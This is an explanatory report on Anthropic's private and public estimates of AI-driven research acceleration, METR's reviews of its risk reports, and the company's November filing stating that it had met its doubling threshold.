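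The private version of Anthropic's estimate was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording made the difference sound larger than it was.

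The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling in the speed of progress. As Cotra explains, the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

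METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the previous risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. The May review also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

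Cotra concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had probably passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Earlier that week, in a filing for its stock-market listing, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met it. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Under the policy, expecting the acceleration is enough to meet the threshold, so the announcement doesn't confirm that AI had already doubled the rate of progress.
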